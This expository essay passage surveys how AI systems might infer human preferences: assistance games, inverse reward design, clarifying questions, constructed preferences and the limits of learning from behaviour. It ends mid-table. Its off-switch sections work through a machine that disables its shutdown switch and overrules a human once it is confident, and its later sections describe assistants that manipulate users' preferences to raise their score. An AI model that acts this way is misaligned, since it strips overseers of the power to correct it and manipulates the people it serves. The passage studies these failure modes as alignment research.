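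Adjustments fitted to each patient would improve the match even if some of the clinicians' decisions were mistakes, so the better match doesn't show that the clinicians had good reasons. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

### A list with no end

Critics of bias modelling point out that psychologists have documented many biases and will no doubt find more. Shah and colleagues think it "seems hopeless" to know exactly which bias a person is showing, and note that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, according to which even a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic for inferring what they want.

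The designer also has to choose the candidate explanations in advance. Evans and colleagues could weigh temptation against ignorance because they had put both in their program. If the woman goes to the doughnut shop to see a friend who works there, a program without that explanation will divide the probability among the explanations it has, and may assign nearly all of it to one of them.

Defenders reply that a partial model can still reduce error. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a program that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength inferred rewards better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. In two tests, a program did better than the Boltzmann one even though it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, confusing a planner that ignores everything beyond a certain point with one that discounts the future heavily.

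The lunch example shows how this can happen. Suppose the strength of temptation is *k*, so that value now = value on arrival / (1 + *k* × delay). Fix the doughnut's value at 6 and *b* at 0.85, as before. Her purchases then imply these values for the salad:

| Assumed strength of temptation, *k* | Inferred value of the salad |
|---|---|
| 0 (no temptation) | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 |

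If the true strength *k* is 1, a designer who assumes 0.5 or 2 gets the salad's value wrong but still correctly ranks it above the doughnut. Any assumed *k* above 0.2 gives the same ranking.

This defence is weaker for real people, because Chan and colleagues knew which biases their simulated people had. In the lunch example, a partial model works only if temptation is the problem. If the woman simply likes doughnuts, the true *k* is 0 and the salad is worth 5 to her. A designer who assumes *k* = 1 will estimate that it is worth 10 to her, and the assistant will order her a salad every day.

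## Asking people, and staying uncertain about the answer

An assistant that orders the woman a salad every day because it assumes she is tempted by doughnuts could ask her whether it is right. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues think that, even after asking, an agent should never treat its estimate of what people want as final, and should treat whatever people say and do as more evidence. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed giving machines no specific purpose and designing them to "converge to the right purpose as they go along". Russell argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that this approach could be central to controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

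### One goal, known to one player

Researchers call the formal version an assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The reward that the human and the machine share is

*R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ),

where *s* is the situation, *a*_H and *a*_R are their actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches. It does not take on the human's wants as its own. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to make them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

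Both players gain when the machine learns θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to ask. Standard IRL leaves out teaching because it assumes people do what is best for them at the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, before a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she makes two staples, she gets 1.02, but the robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gets 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. When the two values add up to 1, the best solution is for her to make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55.

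### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same framework in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a machine would let a human switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to decide. Suppose the act is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human, and she knows which.

- Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1.
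- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because she stops the act only when it would do harm.

The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch working, even though nobody has programmed it to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better when the act might be either good or bad.

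The advantage shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 5 − 9*e*, which falls below 1 when *e* is above 4/9. It also shrinks as the machine becomes more certain:

| Chance that the act is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
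| 90% | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 90%, the machine already does slightly better by ignoring a human who errs one time in ten. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. They model human error with the Boltzmann formula, under which people make more mistakes when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off.

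A designer can't solve the problem by making the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. A machine that is too uncertain chooses badly among the acts it could propose, and the resulting loss is larger when it has more acts to choose from.

The timing of the question matters too. If temptation explains the woman's lunches, she is a poor judge of what she wants when she is outside the doughnut shop, and a better one in the morning.

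### Written goals as evidence

Designers often write a goal down instead of letting the machine infer it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written goal as evidence of what the designer meant. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava, which she never thought to mention.

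The method assumes that designers usually write goals that work well in the conditions they have in mind:

P(written goal | true goal) ∝ exp(*b* × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing).

On her maps, a goal that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the goal she wrote. The written goal is therefore no evidence about whether she wants the robot to avoid lava, and the robot should remain uncertain about it.

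A robot that is uncertain about its goal can still cross the lava. Suppose crossing lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal chance, and the shortcut across it saves 3. The shortcut is worth +3 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot score each route by its worst case among the goals that remain plausible. The shortcut then scores −7, so the robot goes round.

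In simulated worlds, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written goal literally, even when it had no lava detector. It did less well when the written goal relied on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets, which could mistake lava for a target. Another drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. We also can't expect the method to work if none of the goals the robot considers is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of the solution.

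### Choosing what to ask

People have limited patience for questions, so a machine needs a way to choose them. A common method picks the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty most. It measures uncertainty by entropy, *H*, in bits (using base-2 logarithms), and scores each question by

expected information = *H* now − average *H* after the answer.

Suppose an assistant gives equal probability to four explanations of why the woman chooses doughnuts: taste, temptation, misjudgement and ignorance. Its uncertainty is 2 bits. Suppose also that she can answer any question accurately, that the better lunch is worth 1.9 and the other 1.2, and that the doughnut is better only if the explanation is taste. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should order salad, which is worth 1.725 on average.

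| Question | Expected information | Expected gain in lunch value |
|---|---|---|
| Do you enjoy doughnuts? (yes in every case) | 0 bits | 0 |
| Would more facts about the two lunches change your order? (yes for misjudgement or ignorance) | 1 bit | 0 |
| If you knew all the facts and ordered a week ahead, what would you have? (a doughnut only for taste) | 0.81 bits | 0.175 |

The second question provides the most information but doesn't help the assistant choose lunch. If she answers yes, the assistant orders salad, as it would have anyway. If she answers no, taste and temptation are equally likely, and neither lunch is better on average. The answer to the third question is exactly what the assistant needs to know.

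In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) therefore choose questions by their expected gain minus a penalty for taking the user's time. Either method needs a model of how people answer, and a wrong model can lead to wrong conclusions, just as a wrong model of choices does in IRL. People's answers can also depend on how a question is phrased, which the next section discusses.

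### Robots that say what they are unsure about

Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to a nearby laptop. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary widely across demonstrations, such as the distance to the laptop. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations.

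The researchers tested the explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. Participants either got no guidance, watched the robot try the task, or heard which feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how well the robot's learned reward function picked out good movements, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.021 with the explanation, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot. The differences were statistically significant, though small. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test what happens when it names the wrong one.

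Giving demonstrations is tiring, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had the robot show people two possible movements and ask which was better. The robot keeps what it learned about features that people demonstrated well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. When it then chooses questions using the usual information formula, it favours those about the neglected features. In simulation, this improved the score over the standard method by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten.

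In a second study with 12 people, both the targeted questions and an explanation of what the robot was unsure about improved its learning. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants showed no significant preference for getting them. One person liked knowing what the robot was unclear about, while another preferred to balance all the features. Balance also seemed to matter in simulations where only one feature needed improvement. Explanations helped at first, but the robot later got worse, because people who attend only to the laptop, for example, don't reveal how much it matters compared with the other features.

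In both studies, the researchers told participants what to care about. This gave the researchers a correct answer to check against, but the studies therefore tested how well people convey a goal they were given, not whether the robot can discover people's own goals.

### Language models that ask

Language models can ask people about preferences that nobody has turned into a list of features. In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues had models interview people about topics such as what they like to read and their moral views. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote unaided, and people found that the interviews took less effort.

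Models rarely ask clarifying questions by default. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), they can recognise an ambiguous request when asked to judge it, but otherwise tend to answer without mentioning the ambiguity. Giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training data that reward fluent questions instead of useful ones, and proposes scoring each question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal.

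Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat a conversation as an assistance game. Their program has a language model list several things the user might mean, predict the user's answer to a question in each case, and estimate how much the answer would improve the result. The program asks the question only if asking is worth more than acting immediately.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the program on a simulated household robot that prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, the program satisfied 56% of preferences for new kinds of user and 59% for familiar ones. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the program asked less when users could correct a wrong answer, because it could act and learn from the correction instead. The users in these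 tests were language models, and the researchers say that trials with real people should come next.

### Scaling up assistance games

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds. The machine has to plan while uncertain about the goal and also predict how the human will respond, which takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor and allowed for humans who are not perfectly rational. Even so, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

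In one task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the person's plan. The pair gains 1 point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and loses 1 point for each mistake. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were usually wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the finished house and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to plan ahead.

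Laidlaw and colleagues also needed simulated people to train with. Models that assumed near-rational choice predicted real players badly and built much too fast. Models that only copied players predicted them well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. Training with models that combined copying with planning produced the best assistants.

With one of these simulated people, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% and reduced the person's actions only to 241. In a study, 16 real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, the assistant often removed the rest.

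This shows that a machine can be useful while it is still uncertain which of an enormous number of goals a person has. But the players worked from a fixed plan that they could see, which is much simpler than deciding what one wants, even in everyday matters. The assistant also learned only by watching, because the game gave it no way to ask questions.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

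In the off-switch game, a machine has an incentive to defer to a human because it is uncertain about what the human wants, so the incentive weakens as the machine learns. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned all it can under its model, a human's objection may no longer change its decision, even if the model is wrong.

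Suppose the machine from the earlier example is 99% sure that its act is good, and its model says that the human decides wrongly 10% of the time. She reaches for the switch. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the act is good falls only to

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92.

Acting is still worth about 8.5, so the machine disables the switch and goes ahead. If its model is right, this is usually the better choice. If the machine never considered the true goal, it has overruled the person who could have corrected it. In 2018 Ryan Carey published small examples in which an error in the machine's reward model removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

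The problem can also arise before the machine is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

One reply is that the human may know facts that the machine doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a machine that knows exactly what the human wants could choose a disastrous act because it lacks an important fact about the world. This gives the machine a reason to defer to her, but only if its model allows that she may know more.

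Another reply is to have the machine check whether its model of the person fits. In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied how a robot might detect that its model is wrong, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. Merker and colleagues cite later methods that flag human input that none of the robot's candidate goals can explain.

Carey instead wants shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified component working correctly, rather than on the whole model of human wants being right. Nate Soares and others tried in 2015 to separate shutdown from the machine's goals, but according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

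Checking the model against a person's behavior reveals a mistake only when the person does something the model can't explain. If the woman buys doughnuts only because of her friend at the shop, a liking for doughnuts would fit her purchases just as well, so the assistant won't detect the mistake.

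## The view that people often have no fixed preferences to infer

Many psychologists think people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one on the spot from whatever the question and the surroundings bring to mind. Even an assistant that asks the woman what she wants for lunch assumes that she already has an answer. If she has none, the θ in an assistance game corresponds to nothing in her head before the question, and the assistant's way of asking partly determines what it learns.

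If people construct their preferences, two ways of asking can produce steady averages that disagree, and more data would only make the disagreement clearer. Noisy choices would instead vary around a true value, so a researcher could remove the noise by averaging many answers.

### Two questions, two rankings

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed students pairs of bets, each pair made up of a safe bet and a long shot worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose between the bets in each pair and later named a selling price for each bet. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. A common explanation is that people pricing a bet start from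 the amount they could win and adjust it too little.

Suppose a student prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but prefers the safe bet in a straight choice. If she acts on all these answers, a dealer can sell her the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. She again has no bet, but is $2 poorer.

Later experiments replicated the effect. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again in 1973 among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that it would disappear under proper incentives, but it persisted.

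Rankings can also reverse when people judge options one at a time. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a study with two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while people who compared them favoured the second. Two developers could likewise infer opposite reward functions from similar people if one collected ratings of single chatbot answers and the other collected comparisons.

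### Prices that follow irrelevant digits

Ariely and colleagues also tested whether people know how much they value ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

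The digits are close to random, but they affected the prices students offered for all six products. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one.

Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that a person starts with a wide range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If she happens to agree to pay $25, she treats that answer as a precedent and must then value the better wine at more than $25. Her later choices will be consistent with each other, and a reward function will fit them well, even though chance determined the overall level of her prices.

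In another experiment, the researchers played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second screech, so that everyone knew what they were pricing. They asked some people if they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others if they would for 50 cents. When people then set their own prices for hearing more, the first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60.

Later results are mixed. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a study by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis that found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis and two other economists also reported a failure to replicate the original work, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that those results were entirely consistent with it. Maniadis later co-wrote a meta-analysis of 53 studies,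 which found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early reports, and no clear difference when real money was at stake. The effect was larger when the starting number was not random. A non-random number may tell people something about the product, so part of that larger effect could be sensible learning.

So the threefold differences in price are probably not typical. Even in the original data, people's rankings were much steadier than their prices. An assistant can rely on the ranking to pick the better wine, but not to decide whether the wine is worth its price.

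### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. In a 2005 experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases they readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice choice blindness.

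The team later found the same effect among shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In a 2014 study of faces, people who had accepted a swap and then chose again were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected, seemingly because they believed they had preferred it.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013. For some choices, before people saw the photograph again, a trained interviewer helped them describe how they had chosen. People noticed 80% of the swaps after these interviews. Many people may therefore have had reasons and lost track of them, rather than having had none. The choices were also trivial, and most people would notice a swap in a choice as important as whom to marry.

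### The inner rational agent

Economists who study biases have usually responded to such findings by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. The models of temptation and false belief described earlier have the same aim.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that purification assumes a flawless reasoner trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain people's errors, but take for granted that the reasoner underneath has consistent preferences. In one experiment Infante and colleagues discuss, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational,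 but the data don't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low.

Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment about a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but to rank them he still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and they know of no argument that there must be a single correct way to do so. If reasoning leaves the matter open, he breaks no rule by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does. Removing Joe's errors therefore does not reveal a hidden preference for cake or fruit. If a rational person had to rank everything, SuperReasoner would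 have to invent a ranking, which would tell us almost nothing about Joe.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as buying the same electricity on a more expensive tariff, because everyone prefers to pay less for the same thing. They also allow that a model with two competing systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. The woman at the doughnut shop is somewhere in between. If she sincerely says every morning that she wants the salad, and can say why, she gives an assistant more evidence of what she wants than Joe does.

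*The Econ within or the Econ above: On the plausibility of preference purification* is a reply that defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be the ones that would make someone's attitudes coherent, whether or not they already exist in any part of the mind. This answers the psychological objection, but someone who values a mug at both $3.12 and $7.12 could become coherent by settling on either price or one in between.

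### Judging welfare where choices agree

Another reply is to stop looking for hidden preferences and rely on the choices that don't change. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that behaviour usually has a good deal of order in it. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the display or an arbitrary number, which can affect a choice but shouldn't affect a judgement of welfare. They then define

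*x* P\* *y* if *y* is never chosen when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

Suppose a person values a mug at $3.12 or $7.12, depending on how someone asks. The criterion then ranks the mug above $2 and below $10, but gives no ranking between the mug and $5. Bernheim and Rangel recommend accepting that ambiguity. They prove that P\* never cycles, even when the underlying choices do, so a planner who follows it can't be led round a loop of "improvements" like the student with her two bets. If the irrelevant influences are small, the criterion comes close to ordinary welfare economics.

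This is a good answer to the claim that unstable preferences make all inference pointless. A person's price for a keyboard may depend on random digits, but almost nobody preferred the trackball to the keyboard. The criterion is less useful in disputed cases. If the woman orders salad in advance but buys doughnuts at the shop, the criterion ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because she fully appreciates the reward only in the moment. They allow an analyst to discard one kind of choice, but the analyst's reason for doing so has to come from something other than the choices.

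The criterion is also strict. Someone who chooses with Boltzmann noise will occasionally choose almost anything, so P\* would rank hardly any of their options unless the analyst first filtered out the noise, which would again require a behavioural model.

### When the assistant can change what people want

Like experimenters and shops, an assistant that talks to someone every day is an irrelevant influence on their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this influence. At each step *t*, the person has a cognitive state θ*ₜ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and the assistant's action can affect the state at the next step. The person can therefore score the same lunch differently at different times, and the designer has to decide which scores count.

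Suppose an assistant orders three lunches for the woman, who initially values a salad at 2 and a doughnut at 0. After the first lunch, it can persuade her to value a salad at 1 and a doughnut at 4. The table gives the total value of three plans under three standards.

| Plan | Judged by her self at the start | Judged by her self at each lunch | Judged by her self at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three salads, no persuasion | **6** | 6 | 6 |
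| Salad, persuasion, two doughnuts | 2 | **10** | 9 |
| Doughnut, persuasion, two doughnuts | 0 | 8 | **12** |

The best plan differs under each standard. The second and third both reward the assistant for changing her tastes, because the new tastes are easier to satisfy. The third rewards this most, because her final self also approves of the doughnut she didn't want on the first day. The assistant can therefore manipulate her without intending to, just by searching for the plan with the highest score.

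Carroll and colleagues argue that familiar training methods contain such standards even though no one chose them. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time counts each click as the user makes it, which is close to the second standard. RLHF for chatbots is close to the third, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. A later section covers whether trained systems behave this way.

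Judging by the initial self has problems too, though it looks safer. A therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he endorses unhealthy habits of thought may keep encouraging them after he would have begun to question them. An assistant that follows this standard can also change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he is unhappy.

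Making the assistant short-sighted doesn't reliably help either. It removes the incentive for slow persuasion that is only rewarded later, but clickbait is rewarded immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead will account for the resulting loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a fault in each. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the assistant, which rules out helping anyone to improve on them. Another uses the preferences of a single privileged self, and they put Evans and colleagues' correction for biases in this category. The most cautious standard allows a plan only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. If the woman would have eaten three salads anyway, this standard forbids both plans with doughnuts, but it leaves the assistant with nothing useful to do.

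Influence is sometimes welcome, since teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. The numbers in the table would also fit a music teacher whose pupil dislikes Bach at first and comes to love him. Most people would judge that case differently, but the mathematics is the same in both. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

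### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They reject four ideas that they find throughout the field:

- Human behaviour is roughly the maximisation of a utility or reward function.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility.
- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
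- A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They object to the first idea on the grounds that people form preferences by applying their values and reasons to a particular choice. In their three-stage model, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health and enjoyment, weighs these standards against each other where possible, and then decides. The second stage may fail. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, but not find them equal either. A reward function gives every option a single number, so it can't represent two options that are neither ranked nor equal.

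Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the second idea fails because a rational agent need not have complete preferences. They also see a practical advantage in building systems with incomplete preferences. A system that adds up reward across all its tasks has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. A system with no preference between one task and another would lack this incentive, although they admit that nobody yet knows how to build such systems at scale.

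Proponents of this view don't object to reward functions for narrow jobs. Someone buying groceries is usually willing to trade quality against cost, and a learned reward can represent that trade-off. A general assistant that serves a person for years is different, because her preferences will change and may conflict. Appealing to the preferences she would have if better informed helps when she changes her mind by learning something, but not when she takes up a new way of life, since neither her old nor her new preferences are better informed.

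For such systems, they propose alignment with the norms of a social role. A good assistant helps someone with a hard choice without claiming to be certain what they want or pretending to know the answer. It lets a person's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others. When a system affects many people, those people should negotiate its norms, much as drivers follow the same traffic rules without agreeing on where to go.

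Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do part of this but call it something else. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually judge which is more helpful or truthful, rather than which they would personally enjoy. The reward model therefore learns an approximate standard of good assistance, not what anyone privately wants.

### Thick models of value and later work

In December 2025, two of the same researchers and many others developed the idea further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They call for "thick models of value", which would represent why people care about something as well as how they rank it. They require such a model to separate lasting values from addictions and passing fads, represent shared norms as well as individual wants, and preserve the reasons behind a value so that a system can apply it to new cases. If a user asks about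 health, for example, an assistant should find out whether she wants vitality and joy or simply a longer life.

Edelman and colleagues think the repairs to the preference approach already depend on such models. Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made under ancillary conditions, but someone has to decide which conditions count as ancillary. Even choosing which comparisons to ask people about takes a theory of value, because the possible comparisons are endless. Edelman and colleagues are also dissatisfied with written principles, such as the constitutions some companies use to train chatbots, when nothing specifies what a value is or how one value supports another. They acknowledge that their own alternative is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

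One difficulty is that values change too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate of the person's values a fraction λ of the way towards the values they now hold. The person moves a fraction α towards the assistant's estimate and a fraction *w* towards the values that suit current conditions. If conditions shift by *v* per step, and we leave out friends and chance, the equations imply that the person ends up trailing behind them by

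(*v* / *w*) × (1 + α / λ).

With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, someone without an assistant trails by 0.1. With an assistant that learns slowly (λ = 0.05) and pulls fairly hard (α = 0.1), they trail by 0.3. A faithful assistant with an outdated picture of someone can therefore keep them at values they would otherwise have given up. Because the person and the assistant still agree, the person has no reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt as people change.

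Their model assumes that an assistant makes people more like its picture of them, and that a better-aligned assistant has a stronger effect because people trust it more. The risk of lock-in follows largely from those assumptions. They do cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's views. In one, short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

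### Norms have to be inferred too

Defenders of preference inference can reply that changing the target does not remove the problem, because a machine can learn what counts as good assistance only from what people say and do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that preferences still serve as data for learning norms, and that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences to help. Raters who judge helpfulness get tired, misunderstand instructions and respond to flattery, so a developer needs a behavioural model of them as well.

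Norms may be no more fixed than tastes. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a survey about moral principles and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after they had answered. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. Where people have not agreed on a norm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the one they would hypothetically agree on. Nobody can observe this hypothetical agreement, just as nobody can observe someone's informed preferences.

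Norms do have some advantages as a target. People write them down, argue about them in public and object when someone breaks them, which gives a machine more evidence than it would get from watching what one person eats for lunch. A norm can also settle part of a case that preferences leave open. For example, a norm against talking people into new tastes to make them easier to please would rule out the two plans that involve persuasion, whichever of the woman's selves is right about doughnuts. It would not settle whether she wants the salad, so the assistant would still have to find that out.

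## Whether behaviour alone can separate wants from mistakes

Every method so far for inferring what people want has needed an assumption about how wants lead to choices. If a program could learn this assumption from behaviour too, nobody would have to supply it.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no program can separate wants from mistakes using behaviour alone, however much it observes. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. The proof is short and hard to dispute, but people disagree about the simplicity argument and about how much the result matters in practice.

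### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Suppose an observer knows the woman's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so that watching her for longer would add nothing. The observer wants to split this policy into a reward function (what she wants) and a planner (how she pursues it). Three steps show that her behaviour doesn't determine the split:

1. Pick any policy π and any reward function *R*.
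2. Define a planner *p* that ignores its input and always returns π.
3. Then *p*(*R*) = π, so this planner and this reward function together fit the behaviour perfectly.

*R* could be anything. The woman might care only about the number of pigeons on High Street and have a planner that ignores them. This explanation is absurd, but it is consistent with anything she buys.

Watching someone in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity about their wants if the observer has a correct behavioural model. It doesn't work here, because we can treat all the environments as one large environment, in which each state records which environment the person is in, and repeat the same three steps.

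Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be without a further premise. They call the missing premises normative assumptions.

### Three explanations of the same lunches

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers policies that always take the same action in the same state. To fit the woman's lunches into this framework, we can include the date in the state, so that she buys a doughnut on seven particular days out of ten and a salad on the other three. Let *R*_π be a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for anything else. Three pairs then fit her lunches perfectly:

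- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** The planner returns her actual lunches whatever the reward function says. She wants nothing and buys lunch by rote.
- **Greedy planner, *R*_π.** The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is always the one she took. Every day she wanted exactly the lunch she bought.
- **Anti-greedy planner, −*R*_π.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The lunch she bought scores −1 and the other scores 0, so she buys the one that scores −1. Every day she wanted the other lunch and failed to get it.

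These pairs predict the same lunches, but an assistant would place different orders depending on which reward function it tried to maximise. The table uses the earlier values, 1.9 for the better lunch and 1.2 for the worse one.

| Reward function | The assistant's orders | Average loss if she is tempted | Average loss if she likes doughnuts better |
|---|---|---|---|
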